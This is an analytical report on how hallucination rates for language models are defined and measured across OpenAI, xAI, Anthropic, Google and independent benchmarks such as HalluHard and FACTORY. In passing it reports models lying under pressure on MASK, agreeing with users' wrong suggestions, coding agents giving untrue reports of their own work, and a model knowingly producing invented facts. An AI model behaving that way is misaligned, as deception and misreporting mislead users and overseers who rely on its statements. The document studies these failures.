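OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship model, Sol, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI again used conversations flagged by users, but dropped the claim-level rate. It instead reported whether a response contained any error, and whether the model repeated the error the user had flagged.

The response-level rates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 also can't be compared directly. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cards counted responses with at least one major error, while the GPT-5.6 card counts responses with any error, which is a stricter standard.

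Sol made "slightly fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors "significantly less often". OpenAI also found that larger models tended to be more accurate than smaller ones.

The measure counts responses, so "fewer factual errors" here must mean fewer responses with an error. Shorter answers could produce a slight drop like this. Sol's HealthBench answers averaged 1,764 characters, 24% fewer than GPT-5.5's 2,313. If Sol was similarly brief in the flagged conversations, its individual claims may have been no more reliable than GPT-5.5's. The claim-level rate would have shown whether they were more reliable.

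The large drop in repeated errors helps users who would otherwise have received the same wrong answer again. But Sol's overall response-level rate barely improved, so the model probably made new errors in place of at least some of the old ones.

OpenAI used the same two measures to compare GPT-6 Astra with Sol. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones, especially at very low reasoning settings. Answer length is less likely to explain the improvement this time, because Astra's HealthBench answers averaged 1,760 characters, almost the same as Sol's. Of the flagship comparisons since GPT-5.5, this one gives the best evidence of a real gain in accuracy, although the bias toward newer models still applies.

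### The August 2026 update

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a separate card dated August 6, reports claim-level hallucination rates again. It covers new versions of Sol and Luna that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. The change affects many more people than a flagship release because one of the new models became the default for free users.

The card uses three sets of prompts:

- "factuality-heavy" prompts, which represent ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts
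- conversations that users of earlier models had flagged
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

A grading model with web access checked the answers. OpenAI measured the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. Sol's error rates were roughly 60% below GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial prompts and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI doesn't specify in the text whether these reductions are for claims, responses or both.

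The factuality-heavy set resembles the ChatGPT prompts in the GPT-5 card more than the flagged conversations do, but OpenAI warns that none of the three sets reflects how often errors occur in ordinary use. It chose scenarios where a model is most likely to hallucinate, partly to get "a sensitive research signal over time".

The reduction of roughly 60% reported in August is much larger than July's "slightly fewer", although both results are for models called GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations flagged by users. Most of the difference probably comes from the comparison model. OpenAI compared Sol with GPT-5.5, a reasoning model, in July and with GPT-5.5 Instant, which answers quickly, in August. The August version of Sol is also a different model from July's, and OpenAI ran its safety tests for the August card at the lowest reasoning setting available to users.

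Sol's HealthBench answers were about 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's, which could account for only a small part of the 60% drop in faulty responses. GPT-5.5 Instant had itself made 52.5% and 37.3% fewer false claims on two prompt sets, so quick answers in ChatGPT appear to have improved a great deal during 2026.

### What OpenAI still measures on ordinary conversations

After GPT-5.2, OpenAI continued to test new models on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but mainly for unsafe content and deception. In these tests, OpenAI has the new model rewrite the last response in recent conversations and uses another model to label the result. One deception label is "fabricated facts".

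The results suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that its de-identification process, which removes personal details from conversations, caused false positives. It doesn't explain how, but the labeling model might label a detail as fabricated if that detail has been removed from the user's message. The flagged conversations are also de-identified, and OpenAI doesn't discuss whether the same problem affects the hallucination rates.

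The rate of fabricated facts seems to have risen again with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls the overall rate "very low" and notes that the labeling model is less precise for this category.

This label can become more common while the hallucination rate falls, because the two measure different things. OpenAI defined deception for GPT-5.2 as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. If a model states a wrong date because its training data contained that date, it has made a factual error, but this is not deception under this definition. The deception tests therefore can't replace a hallucination rate on representative prompts. The last such rate in the six cards is for GPT-5.2.

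### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch post of September 3, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains a separate figure called the "internal hallucination benchmark". OpenAI changed the figure twice within about a day. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

| Copy of the launch post | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
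| --- | --- | --- |
| September 3, from 2:23 p.m. to 3:11 p.m. Eastern time | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m., then withdrew it and put it back online. It told Fortune that it couldn't disclose why it withdrew the post, but that the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. Four other metrics changed between the early copies and the one from 5:20 p.m. Some changes favored Astra over its competitors, but others raised the scores of Anthropic's models.

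An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise of "a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson said OpenAI had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

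A few points of noise matter much more for a rate of 4.2% than for a score of 80%. Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's in the first set of figures and about a fifth in the second. Sol was already on the market, but its rate also fell, by 2.8 points compared with 2.2 for Astra. This suggests that OpenAI changed something in the test or its settings, though chance could also have moved both rates.

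Two runs of the same model could plausibly give 4.2% and 2% by chance if the test had fewer than about 475 independent items, but not if it had several thousand. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and "doesn't even include the number of test items".

The benchmark probably measures false claims a model makes about its own capabilities, not about the world. OpenAI lists it under alignment, next to tests of whether the model oversteps its instructions. The launch post has no footnote on the benchmark, but in the text OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra made fewer misleading claims about its own capabilities. OpenAI also reports that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its "capabilities and affordances", meaning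 what it can do and which tools it has. The benchmark's two rates, 12.2% and 4.2%, differ by a factor of 2.9, so this is most likely the same test. A typical failure would then be a model that offers to send an email when it has no access to email.

On that reading, Astra's 4.2% and the 4.5% of incorrect claims in the GPT-5 card measure different things, although people call both hallucination rates. The term has other uses too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra, down from 92% for Sol. Of the knowledge questions that the model failed to answer correctly, this is the share on which it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know.

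## What do other developers report, and do they measure the same thing?

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has published claim-level hallucination rates that resemble OpenAI's. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on short questions instead, and Google's FACTS benchmark gives accuracy scores. Several widely quoted "hallucination rates" have other numerators and denominators, so strong models can have rates anywhere from about 1% to 59%.

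### Grok 4.1

*Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI's November 17 announcement of the model, defines the hallucination rate as the percentage of claims in a response that contain a major or minor error, averaged over responses. xAI tested models on a sample of real information-seeking queries from Grok users and on 500 biography questions from FActScore. (Min and colleagues scored 500 biographies automatically, in addition to the 183 that people checked.) The models could search the web but answered without reasoning first.

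The announcement shows the rates in charts. VentureBeat reported all four figures, and TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* includes three of them.

| Prompts | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries from Grok users | 12.09% | 4.22% | 65% |
| FActScore biographies | 9.89% | 2.97% | 70% |

The drop on the biographies is too large to be due to chance. If each model answered all 500 questions once, the 95% margins of error would be at most about ±1.5 percentage points for Grok 4.1 and ±2.6 for Grok 4 Fast.

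xAI labels the biography result "FActScore" and adds that lower is better. In Min and colleagues' definition, FActScore is the share of claims with support, so higher is better. VentureBeat repeated the label and wrote that Grok 4.1 scored 2.97% on FActScore. Under the original definition, that would mean that about 97% of its claims had no support.

xAI says nothing about the grader. It doesn't name the model, describe the evidence the grader used, or report whether humans checked its verdicts. Like OpenAI, it doesn't explain how it counted undecided claims. They presumably don't count as errors, since the rate is for claims "with major/minor errors".

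Grok 4.1's 4.22% on user queries is close to the 4.5% that OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking on ChatGPT-style prompts, and both rates include minor errors. But they can't be used to rank the two models, because xAI tested only information-seeking queries, while OpenAI's prompts represented ChatGPT conversations in general. xAI also used a stratified sample, drawn from separate groups of queries, so its rate depends on how much weight each group got. The two companies probably averaged differently too.

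Grok 4.1's hallucination rate may be lower partly because the model leaves out details that are easy to get wrong. xAI's announcement shows an old and a new answer to a question about the best places to visit in San Francisco. The older Grok gave seven prices, including $2.50 for a transit ride and $10 for the top of Coit Tower, while Grok 4.1 gave none. Prices go out of date, so a model that omits them avoids those errors. This is weak evidence, because it's one example that xAI picked to show how the model responds. xAI doesn't report the number of claims per response, which would help settle the question.

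### Honesty tests in the Grok cards

xAI's separate *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from the same day, gives no hallucination rate. There, xAI measures honesty with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model lies under pressure. The tester gives the model a reason to lie and records its response, then asks in an independent scenario what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

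Like OpenAI's deception tests, MASK doesn't penalize honest mistakes, so dishonesty can rise while the hallucination rate falls. This may have happened with Grok 4.1. Without reasoning, its dishonesty rate was 46%, compared with 43% for Grok 4. It also went along with a user's wrong suggestion 23% of the time, up from 7%. The comparison isn't exact, because the hallucination figures compare Grok 4.1 with Grok 4 Fast rather than Grok 4.

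xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, has no hallucination rate either, but it has a test of overconfidence. xAI asked the model expert-level questions and had it state its confidence in each answer. It then sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and compared average confidence with accuracy in each band. The resulting error fell from 0.58 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for Grok 4.20 in its ordinary single-agent mode. For scale, a model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 32% of the time would have an error of 0.58.

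Grok 4.20 seems to have declined questions when it was unsure. The Decoder reported that it reached a "non-hallucination rate" of 78% on AA-Omniscience, a test of short questions. Artificial Analysis called that rate a record. The equivalent hallucination rate is 22%, but it covers only questions the model failed to answer correctly.

### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

In July 2026 the company, by then doing business as SpaceXAI, again reported a hallucination rate in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). It repeated the test a month later for its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

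| Model | Grok 4.5 card, July | Grok 4.6 card, August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.98% | 0.98% |
| Grok 4.6 | not tested | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.14% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.35% | 3.4% |

SpaceXAI says the rate measures how often a model makes "unsupported or fabricated claims" when it answers one request for information. This could mean the share of claims or the share of responses. If every response had ten claims and one response in a hundred contained a single unsupported claim, the response-level rate would be 1% and the claim-level rate 0.1%. The claim-level reading seems more likely, since 0.1% would be far below the rates OpenAI has published. But the responses may have been short, in which case the two readings would give similar numbers.

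A separate grader flags statements that are unsupported by retrieved information or a known correct answer. If "unsupported" includes claims that the grader could neither confirm nor refute, this standard is stricter than the one xAI applied to Grok 4.1.

The drop from 4.22% to 0.98% is poor evidence of a fourfold improvement because the test conditions differed. Grok 4.1 answered without reasoning, while Grok 4.5 ran at high reasoning effort. SpaceXAI doesn't say whether it used the same prompts or grader, and neither newer model card has a FActScore result.

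Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5 on the test (1.7% versus 0.98%), and SpaceXAI doesn't explain why. The difference could be chance if the test used fewer than about 2,000 independent items per model, but SpaceXAI doesn't publish how many it used.

The rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from a competitor's private test, so they deserve some caution. The July card also seems to contain a copying mistake in the same section as the hallucination rates. On DeepSearchQA, a test of answering questions by searching, SpaceXAI lists 40.7% for Opus 4.8 and 38.4% for Grok 4.5, the same scores it lists for them on RelBench, an unrelated test of predictions from databases. In August SpaceXAI put the DeepSearchQA scores at 84.8% and 85.3%. The hallucination rates differ between the cards only by rounding, which suggests that SpaceXAI reused them.

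Grok's honesty scores also changed with the grading. The dishonesty rate on MASK was 27% for Grok 4.20 and 0.67% for Grok 4.5, but by then SpaceXAI had stopped counting responses in which the model is obviously playing a role.

Another test in the July card, FalseClaimBench, checks whether a coding agent tells the truth about its own work, for example when it says it fixed a bug. SpaceXAI found 84% of Grok 4.5's reports fully true, compared with 59% of Opus 4.8's. FalseClaimBench is more like OpenAI's test of misleading statements about capabilities than a test of facts about the world.

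SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), the announcement of September 21, has no factuality figure.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's honesty tests for Claude Opus 5 don't include a claim-level hallucination rate. The model's *System Card* (July 2026) reports its factual accuracy without web access on the public part of AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics. Each answer was scored as a whole, as correct, incorrect or an abstention.

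Opus 5 had a net score of 0.49, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. Anthropic reports that its accuracy was 11% higher than Claude Opus 4.8's and its hallucination rate 6% higher. If both figures are percentage points of all questions, Opus 5 attempted about 17 more questions in every hundred than Opus 4.8 did, and got 11 more right and 6 more wrong.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one correct answer cancels one wrong answer, so Opus 5 comes out about five points ahead. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, Opus 5 comes out one point behind. Anthropic's summary is that Opus 5 is the more accurate of the two but "hallucinates factual claims slightly more". The evidence in the honesty section is about answers to short questions, although "factual claims" might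 suggest a claim-level test.

The other honesty tests for Opus 5 don't measure the accuracy of long answers either. Anthropic used MASK, and also tested whether the model reports flaws in a dataset, reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command, and investigates properly before taking a drastic action. Opus 5 got full or nearly full marks on the last three, but a model could do that and still make mistakes in a biography.

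Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity in transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, most of them from an early version of Opus 5. In some of these transcripts, the model internally represented invented facts as fabrications while it produced them. A claim-level rate would count these fabrications the same as honest mistakes.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, also describes separate evaluations of "factual" and "input" hallucinations. Input hallucinations are presumably details a model invents about its input, such as the contents of a missing file.

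### Google's FACTS benchmark

Google's FACTS Leaderboard scores models on four kinds of factual accuracy. One part, Grounding, tests answers about a document supplied with the question. The other three test answers from memory, answers found by searching the web, and answers about images.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that even the best models get facts wrong roughly one time in three. That figure is the gap between the top score and 100%, which differs from a hallucination rate because a model also loses accuracy when it declines a question. If a model answers 67 of 100 questions correctly, gets 13 wrong and declines 20, its score is 33 points below 100%, but it gave wrong answers to only 13% of the questions.

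The Grounding score rates whole answers rather than individual claims. An answer passes only if the document supports all of it and it adequately addresses the request. A long answer with one unsupported sentence fails, just like an answer that is wrong throughout. Hacks/Hackers also advises caution because Google develops some of the models on its own leaderboard.

### Other quantities called "hallucination rate"

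SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and a leaderboard from the software company Vectara all produce figures that people quote as hallucination rates. The table compares them with the claim-level rate xAI used for Grok 4.1.

| Measure | Task | Numerator | Denominator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim-level rate | long answers | claims with an error | claims checked |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | wrong answers | all questions |
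| AA-Omniscience | short factual questions | wrong answers | questions not answered correctly |
| Vectara's leaderboard | summaries of supplied documents | summaries with unsupported content | summaries produced |

In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 40% for gpt-5-thinking on SimpleQA, compared with about 1% on long answers. The model couldn't search the web during the SimpleQA test, but this explains only part of the gap, because its rate on the FActScore prompts with browsing off was 3.7%, still about eleven times lower.

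The questions matter more, because OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that its earlier models tended to get wrong, each asking for a single specific fact. In a biography, the model largely picks its own facts, and many of them are easy. The 40% figure is a reasonable guide to how the model did on hard trivia from memory, but it greatly overstates how many statements in an ordinary long answer are false.

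**AA-Omniscience** calculates the hallucination rate only over questions that the model didn't answer correctly, as with the 51% reported for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

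A model can be right more often than another, and wrong less often, and still have the higher rate. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Declined | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 15% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 29% | 16% |
| AA-Omniscience rate | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |

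Model B gives 30 more right answers and five fewer wrong ones, but its AA-Omniscience rate is almost twice as high. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, and Model B has fewer of those questions and guesses on most of them instead of declining. A model that answers 99 questions correctly and gets one wrong has a rate of 100%, because it never declined.

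*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy of all the models tested on AA-Omniscience but ranked 15th on the non-hallucination rate. It still came first on the overall index, which weighs correct answers against invented ones.

The rate helps show whether a model will admit that it doesn't know an answer. The share of all questions that a model got wrong is this rate multiplied by the share it didn't answer correctly. If GPT-6.2 Astra had answered 60% of the questions correctly, its rate of 59% would mean that about 24% of its responses were wrong. If it had answered 80% correctly, the same rate would mean that about 12% were wrong.

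Long answers have no close equivalent of this rate. A model that lacks someone's birth date can leave it out of a biography, and nobody counts the omission. The closest match to a claim-level rate is the share of attempted questions that a model gets wrong, which is 29% for Model A and 16% for Model B. Even that comparison is loose, because in a long answer the model, rather than the tester, determines which facts are covered.

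Vectara's leaderboard gives each model a set of documents to summarize and counts the summaries that add content the document doesn't support. This fits the narrower definition of hallucination that Bang and colleagues prefer, which covers conflicts with text the user supplied. Each summary is checked only against its document, so if the document gives the wrong year for a battle, a summary that repeats the error passes, while one that corrects it from the model's memory can fail.

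A low rate is reassuring for someone who wants summaries of contracts or meeting notes, but it is weak evidence of how accurate the model is when it has to find the facts itself. The rate is also calculated per summary, so it looks high next to one calculated per claim.

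## What do independent tests of long answers find?

Outside researchers who run several models through the same pipeline report much higher hallucination rates than developers do. In the two main tests, FACTORY (2025) and HalluHard (2026), the share of claims that failed ranged from about 25% to over 90%, depending on the model, the subject and whether the model could search the web. Both tests use deliberately hard prompts, which explains part of the gap. They also count unsupported claims as errors, while OpenAI apparently counts only claims that its grader marks as false, and this difference probably explains much of the rest.

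### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new test, partly because LongFact had become too easy, with hallucination rates for GPT-5 models down to about 1%. The test's 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. One legal question is whether a witness may testify that a man accused of assault had planned to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. A language model wrote many of the questions, and experts reviewed all of them.

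Another language model plays the user. It reads each answer and writes a follow-up question until the conversation contains three answers. Each question comes with an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim.

For law, research and medicine, the pipeline then works as follows:

1. The extractor lists claims that have a citation attached. It skips uncited claims and expressions of uncertainty.
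2. The pipeline samples five claims from each answer, for up to 1,500 claims per model and field.
3. The grader, GPT-5-mini, searches the web and reads the text of the cited source, including PDFs. (SAFE sees only the snippets that Google returns.)
4. The grader decides whether the source exists exactly as cited and whether it fully supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as a hallucination.

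Under this strict standard, a correct statement of law fails if its citation gives the wrong year for the case, and a claim fails if its source supports only part of it. A citation too vague to identify a source counts as an error, but a citation to a page the grader can't open does not.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so Fan and colleagues graded each answer as a whole, failing it if it contained any invented package, import or function call.

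The table shows the results for the larger models at their default reasoning settings. The last column is calculated from the three before it.

| Model | Browsing | Programming (share of responses) | Law (share of cited claims) | Research | Medicine | Average of law, research and medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 30.6% |
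| GPT-5.2 Thinking | on | 15.8% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | off | 32.2% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 25.7% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | off | 31.7% | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | off | 41.2% | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | off | 74.6% | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 77.5% |
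| Kimi K2 Thinking | off | 61.8% | 70.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% | 86.2% |

Fan and colleagues' own averages include programming, so they mix response-level and claim-level hallucination rates. With browsing on, these averages were 30.2% for Opus 4.5 and 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, although the paper's introduction gives about 30% for both.

With browsing off, GPT-5.2 Thinking did best, and Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were too close to rank. With browsing on, Opus 4.5 had a clear lead in research and medicine, but this may partly reflect which sources it cited. On research questions, only 6% to 7% of claims from both GPT-5.2 and Opus had a faulty reference, but the cited source failed to fully support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus's. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open, while Opus cited more encyclopedias. Fan and colleagues think this probably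 explains the gap. If so, a model can lower its hallucination rate on this test by citing simpler sources, without any gain in knowledge.

Two postgraduate students checked about 120 claims from ten research answers. The grader matched their agreed verdict on 97% of references and on 88% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. A rate of 30% is therefore fairly rough, even before accounting for sampling error.

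### FACTORY

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FACTORY*, used people instead of a model to judge the claims. Their study is less useful than HalluHard for ranking models, but it gives better evidence about how prompts affect the results, because they ran the same six models on several prompt sets.

Chen and colleagues had language models write questions about Wikipedia titles. They discarded questions that two Llama models could answer with at least 60% of claims supported. Then 39 people reviewed the remaining questions, spending about five minutes on each to check that it asked for facts, had an answer in trustworthy public sources, and would have the same answer next year. The reviewers edited or rejected about 20% of the questions, leaving 10,156. Chen and colleagues also selected a "hard" set of 421, on which Claude and GPT models had only about half their claims supported.

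The tested models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each received 20 passages retrieved from a large text collection and a request for as many specific details as possible. For each model and prompt set, annotators took 100 sentences, corrected the automatically extracted claims, and searched the web for evidence. They marked each claim supported, unsupported or inconclusive, and only supported claims counted in a model's favor.

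| Prompt set | How the prompts were chosen | Claims without support, approximate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact (250 prompts) | AI-written | 10% |
| FactBench Hard (532) | real user prompts that often led to errors | 15% |
| FACTORY | AI-written, filtered for difficulty, checked by people | 25% |
| FACTORY Hard (421) | the FACTORY prompts on which Claude and GPT models did worst | 40% |

The widely quoted figure of 40% applies only to FACTORY's hard set. It is the share of claims for which annotators found no support online, though *FACTORY*'s abstract describes these claims as "not factual". *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) mistakenly reports that frontier models reach about 40% precision on FACTORY. Their precision on the hard set is about 60%.

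Chen and colleagues' choice of prompts also makes the test unsuitable for ranking models. They filtered the full set for questions that Llama models got wrong, which puts Llama 4 Maverick at a disadvantage, and the hard set puts Claude and GPT at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues work at Meta, which makes Llama. The samples are small too. With 100 sentences, the 95% margin of error on a single model's rate of 40% could be as wide as ±10 percentage points.

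### How much of the gap comes from the prompts?

In FACTORY, changing the prompts raised the hallucination rate from about 10% to 40%, while the models, retrieval method and checking procedure stayed the same and the answers were about equally long. This is the clearest measurement of the effect of prompts, but it probably overstates the increase in false claims. Checks of true claims are more likely to be inconclusive when the subject is obscure, and inconclusive results count as errors.

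It's hard to say what this implies for a model with a rate of 1% on LongFact. If harder prompts also quadrupled its rate, it would be 4%, far below the rates in HalluHard. But the increase needn't be proportional, because a model could get almost everything right about the International Monetary Fund and still make many mistakes about a football coach's first two seasons.

Two results for GPT-5.2 Thinking are more directly comparable. OpenAI reported that, with browsing on, under 1% of the model's claims about law and regulation contained a factual error. On HalluHard's legal questions, also with browsing on, the model's hallucination rate was 35.6%.

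The prompts differ, but the counting rules alone could produce most of this gap. Suppose an answer makes 45 claims, 12 of them with citations. One cited claim is false. Another is true except that it gives the wrong year for a real case, and two more are true but go beyond their cited sources. The 33 uncited claims are all true.

| What counts | Errors | Claims | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cited claims that fail on the reference or on full support, as in HalluHard | 4 | 12 | 33% |
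| cited claims that are false | 1 | 12 | 8.3% |
| all claims that are false | 1 | 45 | 2.2% |

The rate falls by a factor of 15 without any change to the answer.

Fan and colleagues don't say how many of the failed claims were false and how many were true but badly sourced, and they didn't instruct their grader to separate the two. The grader in *CompareDR* (2026) gives separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the evidence as a whole does, with "partial" available for both. The grader in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) distinguishes sources that contradict a claim from those that provide too little evidence. Applying either method to HalluHard's answers would show how much of the 30% to 46% consists of errors that would mislead a reader about the law or a medicine, and how much is poor citation.

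Poor citations matter even when the claim they support is right. A lawyer who makes a sound legal point but files the brief with the wrong case reference, for example, still has a problem.

### What makes a prompt hard?

Models hallucinate more about subjects without a Wikipedia page, according to Fan and colleagues. They cite WildHallucinations, a 2024 test built from real-world queries about named people, places and things.

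Their own programming results show a similar pattern. GPT-5 without thinking gave a faulty answer 28.7% of the time for Python, one of the most widely used languages, compared with 62.0% for Elixir and 63.3% for Scala. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which gave a faulty answer 30.0% of the time for Python, 35.0% for Elixir and 34.0% for Scala. Each figure is based on 150 answers, so the differences between GPT-5.2 Thinking's three rates are within sampling error.

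Half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. Comparing the two halves could help show how a paper's fame affects hallucination rates, but the results tables combine them.

Fan and colleagues also ran an experiment with 350 short questions, some about obscure things and some about things that don't exist. One asked for the dimensions of a real painting by Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents an invented artwork. Models declined more often when the subject was invented, and were more likely to guess wrong when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has seen a little about an obscure painting, enough to prompt a guess, but nothing about an invented one.

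FACTORY prompts are more specific than LongFact prompts. A typical one asks what challenges Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons as head coach of Cape Town City FC and how the team did in league and cup competitions. LongFact prompts typically ask for an overview of a topic, so the model can choose which facts to include.

To separate the effect of specific questions from that of obscure subjects, Chen and colleagues replaced 100 prompts from the hard set with general questions about the names in them, roughly two per prompt. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made fewer unsupported claims on the general questions, so specificity matters. Both models still did worse than models usually do on LongFact, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they also lack knowledge of these subjects. That conclusion is less secure because the models had no retrieved passages, unlike in the main LongFact test.

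**AI-written questions.** Chen and colleagues found faulty prompts in the older sets. LongFact includes the question "Who is Emilia Chico?", though she isn't well known enough for the answer to be checked. Another LongFact question is about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which was signed in 1494, before the country existed. About 16% of the FactBench Hard prompts contain words such as "best" or "top", which suggest they ask for opinions.

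These faults can raise a hallucination rate, because annotators may find no support for any answer to a faulty question. LongFact still has the lowest rate of the four sets, so its easy questions must lower the rate more than its faulty ones raise it. FACTORY doesn't isolate the effect of human checking, because its prompts were also filtered for difficulty. Scoring the same questions before and after people edited them would measure that effect separately.

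In HalluHard's conversations about law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rise from one answer to the next. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models seeing their earlier answers and building on the mistakes in them. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer turned up again later. For GPT-5.2 without thinking, 34 out of 166 did.

Repetition may be only part of the explanation. The model that plays the user has instructions to ask specific questions about the conversation so far, so later questions are probably harder to answer from general knowledge. In programming, where follow-ups tend to narrow the task to fixing one function, the hallucination rate falls over the conversation. Asking the same question at the start of one conversation and at the end of another would show whether the earlier answers raise the rate.

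**Prompts seen in training.** FActScore's prompts have been public since 2023 and LongFact's since 2024, so newer models may have encountered them in training. None of these studies measures how much this lowers the rates. Memorizing the prompts helps less than it would on a quiz, because LongFact has no answer key. But developers can train on similar prompts, as Huang and Chen did with questions made by LongFact's method. Comparing results on old and newly written prompts wouldn't isolate the effect, because the new prompts may be easier or harder, as the regenerated LongFact showed. FACTORY and HalluHard are also public now, so the same doubt will apply to future models' results on them.

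### Reports written by research agents

A deep-research agent plans a series of web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. These reports are long and contain many claims, but the agent can consult its sources as it writes, which should help it avoid false claims.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tested six deep research agents on 100 tasks. They split the agents' final reports and intermediate summaries into claims. An automatic grader then compared each claim in a report with the documents it cited, and each intermediate claim with everything the agent had retrieved so far. A claim counted as misattributed if the cited documents didn't support it but another retrieved document did, and as fabricated if nothing the agent had retrieved supported it.

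| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% |

Ranking the agents by fabricated claims instead of the total changes the order. Salesforce's agent moves from last to second, while OpenAI's drops from near the top to fifth. The fabrication column is more relevant to readers who want to know whether the statements have any support, and the total is more relevant to those who plan to follow the citations.

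Under this definition, even a true claim counts as fabricated if no retrieved page mentions it. An agent could correctly state from memory that Paris is the capital of France and still be marked wrong for this reason. The grader also makes mistakes. It was 95.2% accurate on one standard fact-checking dataset and 87.3% accurate on another, so wrongly flagged claims could make up a sizable part of a 10% to 15% fabrication rate.

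The tasks were also unusually difficult. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of them because two other agents had hallucinated most on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes two other tests. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level tasks, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search. On DRACO, whose 100 tasks come from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 68% for factual accuracy and 65% for citation quality. DRACO grades reports against a list of criteria with penalties, so a score of 68% doesn't mean 32% of the claims were false.

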